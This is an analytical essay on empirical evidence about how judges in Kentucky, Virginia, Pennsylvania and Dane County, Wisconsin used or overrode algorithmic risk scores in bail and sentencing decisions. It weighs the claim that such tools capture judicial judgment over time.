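Suppose the checklist rates a man as low risk although he has just threatened his neighbour. A judge can release him without mentioning the threat, but a judge who requires money bail because of it must give a reason. The rule makes disagreeing with the checklist more work than agreeing with it. The alerts that some Chinese courts' software raises about unusual sentences have the same effect.

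There is still a good case for requiring judges to explain only their departures from the recommendation. An almost unanimous legislature adopted the recommendation as policy, and legislatures often require officials to explain exceptions to a general rule. Albright finds that 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, but that judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Recommending release only for scores below 4 would have kept releases at that level. The statistics didn't require a higher cut-off, but the state deliberately changed its policy and chose scores below 14 because it wanted judges to be more lenient.

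Explained departures are also easier to challenge. Preston (2011), a public defender writing days after the law took effect, warned that courts that kept their old detention practices would be violating the new laws or "bending the new laws to fit their current practices". He urged defence lawyers to appeal often and early. Such appeals are easier to win when the judge has stated a fact the lawyer can dispute than when the judge has given only the words "flight risk".

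The asymmetry is easier to defend because Kentucky's law recommended only release, never detention, so the duty to explain fell on decisions that could keep someone in jail. Courts have good reason to explain those decisions whether or not they use a score. The Kentucky Revised Statutes also contained a general presumption of release that did not depend on any score. Kentucky's experience does not support a rule that recommends detention for high scorers and requires reasons only from judges who release them. Under such a rule, a person could be held in jail without any explanation.

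### How often judges followed the recommendation

In 2018, Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, published the first study of the law's effects. She tracked bail decisions before the change and for several years afterwards. The Intercept (2020) reported that in the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

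Her figure covers the whole reform, including the compulsory score and the recommendation. It also overstates how many more people went home, since some would have left jail anyway by paying money bail.

Even when its effect was strongest, the recommendation did not determine the outcome of most cases. Albright reports the share of lenient decisions before the law and the change afterward. Adding the two gives a rough override rate for the law's first two years in effect.

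| Risk score | Lenient bail before the law | Estimated increase | Approximate override rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate (0–13) | 31% | 15 points | 54% |
| 0 | 60% | 15 points | 25% |
| 13 | 18% | 10 points | 72% |

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in only 46% of the cases where it applied, and about two-thirds of those would have matched without it. Judges followed it most often for people with no risk factors, whom they had usually released before, and least often for people just below the high-risk cut-off, where the legislature was asking for the biggest change. Since the law recommended only leniency, judges could override it only by being stricter. This pattern is consistent with judges fearing blame for releasing people, but it doesn't show whether they would have resisted a recommendation to detain as strongly.

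The average hides large differences between judges. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe very wide variation in how closely judges followed the recommendations, and stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60% of the state's cases were still subject to money bail and that a defendant's chance of staying in jail depended on the county.

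These differences may have affected racial equality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of research on judges' resistance to risk tools, states that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. Judges may have overridden the recommendation more often for Black defendants, but disparities could also grow without any judge treating the two groups differently. Suppose two counties each grant lenient bail to 30% of defendants. After a reform, the first raises its rate to 60% and the second changes nothing. If 80% of white defendants live in the first county and 80% of Black defendants live in the second, lenient bail now goes to 54% of white defendants and 36% of Black defendants. Albright's main estimates do not distinguish between these explanations, because she uses race and judge only as control variables and does not estimate separate effects for them.

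The effect of Kentucky's law was largest at the start and then shrank, although the law remained in force. This counts against Simoncini's claim that an automatic system captures decisions over time. However, the state stopped using this checklist in mid-2013, so the later years of Stevenson's study involve a different instrument, which some judges may have trusted less. But if evaluations generally gain influence over judges with time, a change of checklist should not have undone so much of the effect.

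### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson's result does not separate the effect of the risk level, which judges now had to hear, from the effect of the recommendation that came with it. Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, set out to separate the two. She could do so because Kentucky calculated the score the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, while the recommendation began in June 2011. Her data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions. She left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, since the mix of defendants would otherwise have changed too.

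Albright first compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which came with the recommendation, with high-risk cases, before and after the law. Lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases.

She then looked at the cut-off between 13 and 14 points, where defendants are nearly identical on the checklist but only those with 13 get the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The recommendation didn't cause all of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for these defendants, and those just above the cut-off were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 percentage points, her initial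 estimate of the recommendation's effect. That is an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who got lenient bail.

That estimate would be too high if some judges had not heard the risk level before it became compulsory. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had used them in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%.

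The lower limit is uncertain because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the 80% is itself an estimate. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower limit at about zero. Her other check is more convincing. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, so the words "low risk" gave the judge no new information. Lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

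Albright's estimate for borderline cases has fallen across versions of the paper. It was 50% in Albright (2024), 40% in the Minneapolis Fed's working paper version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, and 30% to 40% in the 2025 version. Her abstract still gave that range in June 2026.

### Blame without new information

If judges already knew the risk level, a recommendation derived from it should not have changed their estimate of the danger. Albright argues that it changed how much blame they would face for a mistake. A mistaken release draws far more blame than a mistaken detention, and a recommendation of release lets the judge share that blame with the legislature.

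In her model, a judge compares the expected loss from each choice. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time and the judge assigns a loss of 1 to detaining someone, so money bail has an expected loss of 0.5. Suppose also that the judge assigns a loss of 4 to the public criticism that follows if a released defendant commits a crime. The judge then prefers lenient bail only if the risk of a crime is below 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the loss from criticism to 2, the limit rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk now gets lenient bail, even though the judge thinks he is as dangerous as before.

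In Albright's account, a judge may examine the whole file and think the checklist is poor, yet follow the recommendation for protection from blame. This differs from automation bias. Teaching judges about the checklist's errors might reduce automation bias, but it would do little to ease their concern about blame. Requiring specific reasons for agreeing with the recommendation, as well as for departing from it, might do more, but it would lengthen calls in thousands of routine cases.

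Albright's data are better evidence that the recommendation mattered than of why it did. She tests the blame theory against the theory that recommendations only convey information, and the results count against the second. But judges may also have become more lenient because the statute said they "shall" release such defendants, and obeying a statute is part of their job. The duty to give a reason may also have discouraged some departures, even if two words were enough. Albright cites reports that New York judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, but both a judge avoiding blame and one simply obeying the law would say that. The abstract from June 2026 describes the mechanism more broadly than earlier versions did, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

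Evidence from elections gives the blame theory some independent support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. An approaching election makes criticism more damaging to a judge without making the algorithm more accurate. However, judges might become stricter before elections even without a recommendation, so the pattern does not prove that the algorithm itself protected them from blame.

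The blame theory also doesn't easily explain why the effect faded. Kentucky's judges could still point to the legislature in 2016, so their protection from blame should have lasted. Perhaps they learned that the public blamed them anyway, or that nobody questioned an override explained in two words. Neither study establishes whether either of these happened.

Albright's work supports the capture claim's point about liability but weakens its point about the machine's scientific authority, because a recommendation can influence judges without any software behind it. She compares Kentucky's rule to sentencing guidelines and cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when people made arithmetic mistakes in calculating a guideline sentence, those mistakes changed the sentence the judge imposed.

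Like Italy's old presumptions of dangerousness, Kentucky's recommendation was written in a public text that the legislature could change. In June 2026 the Kentucky Revised Statutes still contained the presumption of release and the duty to consider the score. The Kentucky General Assembly (2025) had prepared a bill for its next session that would rewrite the presumption so that the conditions of release depended on the charge as well as the risk.

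For some minor charges, the state has gone further and removed the judge from the first decision. According to the law firm Adams Attorneys, Kentucky's supreme court expanded a programme in 2017 that allows automatic release before the first court appearance. People charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours qualify if they score 7 or less on a newer instrument with a scale of 2 to 12. In these cases the score settles the outcome, because the court adopted a rule that bases release on it.

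## Virginia and Pennsylvania: what became of sentencing tools over the years

Simoncini's claim is about change over time, so testing it requires courts that have used a tool for years. Virginia gave its judges a risk assessment for nonviolent crimes in 2002, and researchers tracked its use until 2017. Its influence shrank over the years, as had happened in Kentucky. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in 2020 after a decade of preparation, and nearly all the judges a researcher interviewed there ignored it.

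### Virginia's box for low-risk offenders

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole, made offenders serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened terms for violent crime. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on risk tools in sentencing, the legislature turned to risk assessment to avert a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. Lawmakers wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and they told the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to find a way to identify them.

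The commission tested a checklist in six judicial circuits and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002. The revised checklist applied to drug, theft and fraud felonies where the offender had no violent convictions and the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It estimated the risk of a new felony conviction within three years of release, based on criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, four more than having been incarcerated five or more times before.

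A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the form. If the total fell below a cut-off, the judge saw a ticked box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page, right under the guideline sentence. Someone facing jail could be diverted to probation or another sentence without custody, and someone facing prison could also be diverted to a shorter term in jail.

Virginia's judges may depart from the guidelines but must justify a departure in writing. The ticked box widened the guideline range to include diversion, so a judge could give a low-risk thief either jail or probation without written reasons. For offenders above the cut-off, probation was still a departure that the judge had to explain. Kentucky, by contrast, required an explanation from judges who overrode a recommendation of leniency. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) also points to a lack of regulations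 on how courts should use risk assessments, including standards for judicial review.

### What changed in Virginia's sentences

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) evaluated the tool in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Their earlier working paper of the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), includes results for the tool's later years. They matched the commission's records of felony sentences with court files, which supplied each defendant's race and gender. Their main comparison covers about 64,700 people sentenced in the two years before and the two years after July 2002. Like Albright in Kentucky, they compared the change for eligible defendants with the change for ineligible ones, and also compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it.

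Judges granted diversion in 44% of the cases where the tool recommended it. Some of those defendants would have avoided custody anyway, since 16% of the people above the cut-off got diversion without a recommendation. Comparing defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it gives a better measure of the tool's effect. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

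Yet across all eligible defendants, neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence changed. Sentences fell by about 7% in the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% in the fifth with the highest. The form did not recommend harsher treatment for high scorers, but judges apparently took an unticked diversion box as advice against diversion, although the legislature had introduced the tool to reduce incarceration. An adherence rate does not capture this influence because it counts only the cases in which the box was ticked.

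Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) summarises a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which found markedly less jail time for people with low scores. Both results can be right if longer sentences for high scorers offset the shorter ones for low scorers. The university calls the tool artificial intelligence, but it was a worksheet on which an official added up points.

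Lawyers as well as judges produced these changes. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow a guilty plea, and the prosecution and defence often agree on a sentence that the judge then approves. Prosecutors knew the risk score while they negotiated, so they were probably responsible for some of the overrides.

In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders, in which a high score could only raise the top of the guideline range, by as much as 300%. Yet the incarceration rate for rape then fell by 5 percentage points, and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges could cite a low score to defend themselves if an offender they had treated leniently committed another crime, and several judges told them so. This fits Albright's blame theory, though the number of cases was small.

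### Which defendants got leniency

Judges did not override the nonviolent tool at random. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares defendants who had the same risk score and guideline sentence and came before the same judge. It also adjusts for a second risk estimate that the researchers built themselves. Converted into percentages, the remaining differences in sentence length are:

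| Characteristic | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Young (under 23) | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, because young people are less mature and many stop offending as they grow up. But the checklist added points for youth, because young people reoffend more often. A judge who spared a 20-year-old with a high score from prison may have accepted the prediction and still thought that prison was the wrong punishment. Unemployment also raised the score, and judges may have felt some sympathy for people who sold drugs or stole because they were poor.

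The longer sentences given to Black defendants have no comparable justification. The comparison is between defendants with the same score, so a higher score cannot explain the gap. Details of the offence missing from the data might explain part of it. Written reasons would have helped to settle the question, but judges did not have to give any when they jailed a low-risk defendant within the guidelines.

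Judges might also have had good reason to override the tool because they knew more about the defendant's risk. Stevenson and Doleac looked for this with a machine-learning model trained on criminal records. After accounting for the tool's score, they found no sign that diversion followed the model's estimate of risk. The test is weak, because the model had no data on what the judge saw in court and predicted hardly better than the tool (the appendix reports AUCs of 0.591 and 0.579). The tool's AUC is so close to chance that a judge who disregards it loses little information.

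Following the tool did not remove racial disparities either. Statewide, they did not measurably change, but among the judges whose sentences differed most around the cut-off, the incarceration rate of Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants. Part of this increase was due to Black defendants' higher scores, and the rest arose because these judges more often spared white defendants with high scores.

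### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. If every low-risk defendant had avoided custody, the incarceration rate among eligible defendants would have fallen by 19 percentage points, according to the appendix. If those facing prison had instead received a year in jail, the rate would have fallen by 7 points. By overriding the tool, judges prevented most of the reduction the legislature had wanted.

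But judges' overrides protected young people. In the working paper, full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with an actual increase of 4 points, mainly because the people it would have spared were older. Full compliance might also have widened the gap between Black and white defendants, but that result disappeared when the researchers assumed that low-risk defendants who faced prison would get a jail term instead of full release.

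The simulation changes only the sentences. In practice, prosecutors who knew that a low score guaranteed release might have brought different charges or refused some plea deals, so the true reduction in incarceration could have been smaller.

### How the influence faded

The difference in sentences around the cut-off was largest in the tool's first two years. It had begun to shrink by the following year, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who got diversion also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

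The falling diversion rate is the weaker evidence because the commission changed the tool over the years. In July 2004 it raised the cut-off by three points, which brought somewhat riskier people into the low-risk group, and in 2013 it revised the checklist again. These changes affect the comparison around the cut-off less, since it always covers people close to the cut-off in force at the time. Stevenson and Doleac mention the decline in the abstract of their working paper but not in the 2024 abstract, so perhaps it was not the result they most wanted to stress.

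They suggest that the tool attracted attention while it was new and the commission was training people to use it, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful. One judge, asked about the assessment, told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics". In a survey they cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the assessment, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience.

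Diversion became rarer among low scorers. A defender of the capture claim might argue that judges had absorbed the checklist's way of thinking and no longer needed the ticked box, but then diversion should have remained at least as common among low scorers as before.

### Pennsylvania's unread recommendation

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing risk tool in 2010. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes how the state's sentencing commission received over 100 public statements on its plans, nearly all hostile, and removed the most controversial features one by one. The version that reached the courts in July 2020 still calculated a risk of reconviction from age, gender and criminal record, but no longer showed judges the score. The sentencing form showed "NA" for people at medium risk and "Additional Information" for people at either low or high risk.

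"Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a presentence report, the kind of document that contained Loomis's COMPAS scores. The commission hoped judges would use these reports to identify more candidates for alternatives to prison. It also wanted judges in different counties to order the reports at more similar rates.

Pruss interviewed 23 people, 15 of them judges from five counties and the others probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's statistics showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

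Most often, the judges ignored the tool because they had no use for it. Some already ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful, since in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. Distrust of algorithms mattered less. Of the four judges who vocally supported other risk tools, three did not regularly consult this one.

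Some judges did not know that the tool existed or where its recommendation appeared. Pruss does not say exactly how many, but 13 of the 15 judges had at least one mistaken belief about the tool, such as that it displayed a risk score. One judge could not believe that the county was using such a tool and telephoned a supervisor during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Pruss approached 86 judges, some of whom declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so those who agreed to talk were probably better informed than the rest.

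The Pennsylvania interviews provide little evidence about slow change, because they took place within three years of the tool's introduction and the judges had never begun to follow it. They are more informative about the role of convenience. To follow the recommendation, a judge had to order a report that could take 60 days or more, whereas ignoring it took no effort. Simoncini attributes capture to the work that an evaluation saves, so his theory would not predict it here, where the evaluation created work. The case does show, however, that judges won't follow a recommendation merely because an official form contains it.

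The reasons for ignoring the recommendation also varied in quality. One judge would not keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks just because of a computer program. That objection is sound when the offence is minor and the wait could be longer than the sentence. A judge who never found the recommendation on the form had no reason for ignoring it.

### Scores that judges cite when it suits them

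*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts who used risk scores to decide on release before trial. It describes judges who neither deferred to the scores nor ignored them. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and some judges received the papers only as the clerk called the case.

Most of these judges knew that the scores contained errors, but many relied on them anyway when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he normally wanted to find out why a defendant had scored high, but if he had just run into court and had no time to read the file, he would go straight to the number. Simoncini predicts this behaviour in hurried judges, though Judge Brown described it as something he did on bad days rather than a growing habit.

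Other judges overrode scores for reasons a defendant could understand and contest. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, she detained a man with a low score who was accused of a violent felony involving an extended gun magazine, telling the court that the charge outweighed the score.

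Judges did not usually give such explanations. They would say "despite the [risk score]" and add a perfunctory remark about the case when a score was politically awkward, and cite the score as scientific support when it was convenient. Judge Hall admitted using scores as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If judges choose whether to mention a score after they have reached a decision, a citation in their reasons is poor evidence that the score influenced it.

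Esthappan, like Albright, finds that judges fear blame for releases, and argues that they use scores mainly to legitimate punitive decisions. But Judge Hall used the score to justify releasing people whom victims wanted locked up. Judges seem to have used scores to shield themselves from blame for both harsh and lenient decisions. The interviews cannot establish which was more common, because Esthappan did not measure the scores' effect on decisions. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with their tool's recommendation. In Virginia, where researchers could check the records, the figure was 44%, although that tool was for sentencing, not bail.

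### Whether these tools were too weak to test the claim

Critics could reply that all this evidence comes from crude tools. A ticked box contains no argument, and it saves a judge little work, because the judge still has to choose a sentence. Pennsylvania's tool offered even less, since the same two words could mean low risk or high risk. A system that sets out a persuasive case, or drafts the judgment itself, would save the judge far more work, and a court with a long backlog would have more reason to accept the help. Courts could also promote such a system more actively than Pennsylvania did its tool. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) believe that the way American courts introduced pretrial tools has limited what the tools could achieve.

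The reply is right about software that writes, because no study of a checklist can establish what judges will do when software writes their reasons for them. Judge Brown's account also suggests that heavier caseloads would make judges rely more even on a number that comes without reasons.

It does not fully explain what happened in Virginia, however. Judges there did not simply resist the tool, because it did change sentences in its first two years. If it influenced them because it was convenient and looked scientific, it still had both qualities ten years later, when its influence had largely gone. The courts in Esthappan's study also had plenty of cases, and their judges still overrode scores they disagreed with.

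Simoncini also made his claim about automatic systems in general and discussed *Loomis* in connection with it. COMPAS has more questions than Virginia's checklist, but it appears to be the same sort of tool. Critics who discount Virginia's example because its tool was too simple would have to discount *Loomis* too.

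## The Dane County trial: bail decisions with and without a risk score

Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed a more direct test of risk scores than Kentucky or Virginia, where researchers had to infer what judges would have done without a tool, mainly by comparing decisions before and after a reform. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County court staff provided a risk score in about half of first bail hearings and withheld it in the rest, using an effectively random rule. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write that, as far as they know, this was the first randomised trial in a real court of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

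### What the Public Safety Assessment computes and recommends

The court used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment instrument developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. By 2020 dozens of American jurisdictions, including three whole states, had adopted it, according to the trial team's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). Court staff can fill it in from records without interviewing the defendant. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history (mostly earlier convictions and missed court dates), but not race or gender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its developers appear to have estimated the weights for these factors with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to whole numbers.

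The PSA scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of a new violent crime. A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines these results with local laws, policies and resources to produce a recommendation. In Dane County it recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which works much like Kentucky's release on recognizance. The formula includes the county's view of how much risk to accept, so a judge can believe every score and still have good grounds to reject the recommendation.

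### How the court ran the trial

A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Only in even-numbered cases did staff print the scores and the recommendation for the person deciding bail and for both lawyers. Prosecutors could not influence the number, and defendants in even- and odd-numbered cases had similar recorded characteristics.

In Dane County, court commissioners rather than judges decide bail at the first hearing. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of cases, so the trial covers many defendants but mostly one person's decisions. A session usually covered 20 to 40 people, with three to seven minutes for each.

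Greiner and colleagues sat in on several sessions and interviewed the officials. Hanson usually read the printout together with the charges and the police affidavit. If the prosecutor wanted something different from the recommendation, Hanson asked why. He normally mentioned the printout when he announced his decision, and a court employee reminded him if he forgot. Defendants therefore had a better chance to contest the score than people who never learn that one exists. Their chance was still slim, because their lawyers got the printout only minutes before the session began.

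PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing in Dane County where the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases. Asmus, presiding, called it "a close call" and said he would order a signature bond and "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He cited no fact about the man in those remarks. They also suggest that the tool decided the matter only because the other arguments were evenly balanced.

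The main published analyses cover 1,891 people from the trial's first year, with one hearing for each person and a year of follow-up. In Imai and colleagues' data, the recorded outcomes were a missed court date (29% of people), a new crime (28%) and a new violent crime (6%). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses an updated version of the data, in which 18% missed a court date.

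### How often the decisions matched the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the tool's recommendation with the actual decision in both groups. They could do this because staff calculated the PSA for every case, including those where nobody in court saw it.

| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
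| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner set a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Adherence rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Most of the agreement between bail decisions and the tool's recommendations would have occurred without the tool. The tool raised the adherence rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the adherence rate with the tool, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' table lists it as the rate without the tool.

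Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions, which is compatible with this rise. The printout made Hanson stricter with some people and more lenient with others, but the changes cancelled out, and each group received exactly 705 signature bonds. They found weak evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

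When the commissioner had the printout, he rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond. This counts against the theory that judges follow scores because they fear blame. A commissioner worried mainly about criticism for releasing people would be expected to reject signature bond recommendations more often than cash bail ones.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

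Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A missed risk occurs when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Needless bail occurs when a judge demands cash from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe needless bail directly because they cannot see what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

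Random assignment offers a way around it. The reasoning runs as follows for new crimes, using Imai and colleagues' counts:

1. Without the printout, 211 of 943 people got a signature bond and committed a new crime. With it, 202 of 948 did. Missed risks therefore fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%.
2. Another 494 people without the printout, and 503 with it, got a signature bond and had no new crime on record. These correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%.
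3. Because the groups are comparable, each should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Every such person got either a correct release or needless bail. If correct releases rose by 0.7 points, needless bail must have fallen by 0.7 points, even though nobody knows how common it was in either group.
4. Adding the two changes together, mistakes fell by a little under 2 points.

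A difference that small could easily be chance, since the margin of error on this simple calculation is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the defendants' characteristics, found no significant change in mistakes for any of the three outcomes. The printout may still have affected accuracy, but probably not by much. If it only ever moved decisions towards the recommendation, it changed about 6 decisions in 100. The best rule the researchers found was to show the printout only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag, which would have reduced mistakes by one percentage point.

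They also looked at just the cases where the tool recommended cash bail, to see whether the printout made Hanson worse at recognising people who would have behaved without it. This comes close to measuring automation bias. Hanson released people for whom the tool recommended cash bail in 17% of all cases when he saw the recommendations, and in 21% when he didn't. But the results for mistakes were much the same as before, with no clear sign that seeing the recommendations made him better or worse at choosing when to override them.

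### How the score would have done alone

Nobody in the trial had bail set by the tool alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to calculate how it would have performed. Only the cases where the tool and the commissioner disagreed matter for this calculation. If the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner set a signature bond, the records show how the person behaved, and therefore which of the two was right. But if the commissioner demanded cash against the recommendation, there is no record of how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore work out the result under the assumptions most and least favourable to the tool and report the range between them, which they narrow using outcomes for comparable people in the other group.

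For violent crime, following the tool in every case would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioner's own decisions, even under the assumption most favourable to the tool. In the 943 cases without the printout, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Only 36 of all 705 people with signature bonds had a new violent crime on record, so at least 159 of the 195 had none and would have faced cash bail needlessly. Following the tool could have spared at most the 89 people from whom the commissioner required cash against its recommendation. The net result would have been needless cash bail in at least 70 more cases.

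Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations also led to more needless bail for the other outcomes, especially for non-white defendants, with generally no significant difference in missed risks. How much each mistake matters is a value judgment, so they tested a wide range of weights. For missed court dates, the commissioner was clearly better than the tool only if needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed risk. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The tool was not clearly better at any weight they tested. Below the thresholds, the data don't show which was better, so the trial can't guide someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times worse than needless bail.

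The harshness of the score's recommendations may have more to do with the county's formula than with the predictions, since officials could have set a higher threshold for recommending cash bail. The researchers also gave the same information to the language model Llama 3, which recommended needless bail more often than the commissioner imposed it. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this result is a poor guide to newer models.

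### The full thirty months

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the complete trial. The printout again moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in cash bail of $500 or less. New crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

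The shift of 13 percentage points for those high scorers is almost as large as the initial effect of Kentucky's bail law, but in the opposite direction. Danser and colleagues' best guess is that the PSA did not classify risk well in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. They also estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the type of bail, so even an excellent tool would have little to improve. If the score was that weak, a critic can fairly say that Hanson relied on it too much for the high scorers, even though he gave nearly half of them signature bonds.

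Hanson thought the tool improved his decisions. Asked in December 2019 how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, he said, "I'd be astonished." He also said he paid less attention to the recommendation than to the scores. His confidence is another reason to be wary of judges' accounts of how a score affects them.

### What one commissioner's decisions leave open

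Hanson told the researchers that he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he was right, the tool also influenced some decisions in the comparison group, and the trial understates its effect. The trial measured the effect of adding a printout to a hearing in a court already familiar with the tool, which could be smaller than the effect of introducing the tool.

Nobody measured the reasons the commissioner gave. Researchers know that he usually mentioned the printout, but not whether he named fewer facts about the defendant or spent less time thinking when he had one. A commissioner could impose the same bail with or without a score but explain it less fully when he has one. The trial therefore tests whether the score changed outcomes, but not the part of Simoncini's claim about the work of giving reasons.

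The trial also cannot show whether reliance grows over many years. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The interim report appeared that August, so the county made this change before any results were published. Without a comparison group, researchers can no longer repeat the measurement to see whether commissioners have come to treat the printout as routine. Other courts may also differ, since judges varied widely in Kentucky and Virginia.

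### The case against over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their 2026 review that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on automated systems or treat them as mental shortcuts. They base this on the Dane County trial, the high override rates in several studies, and the fading influence of Virginia's tool. They think this evidence should calm fears, particularly among lawyers, that the technology is causing automation bias.

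The review acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence is American, that few of the studies are strong, and that its literature search was not exhaustive. It left out software that drafts documents, so its conclusion covers scores and recommendations that judges read but not reasoning that software writes for them. It also calls for longer studies of how overrides change over time.

Some of the weaker studies suggest larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies and found less incarceration where courts used risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. They call the reduction small, but it would lower a 30% incarceration rate to about 21%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the figure may well be wrong.

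The review is strong evidence against the claim that existing risk tools decide most cases. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, because the average effect can be small even if some judges rely heavily on the tools, or if judges do so only in some cases, such as on the days when Esthappan's Judge Brown had no time to read the file.

### Judges whose overrides beat the algorithm

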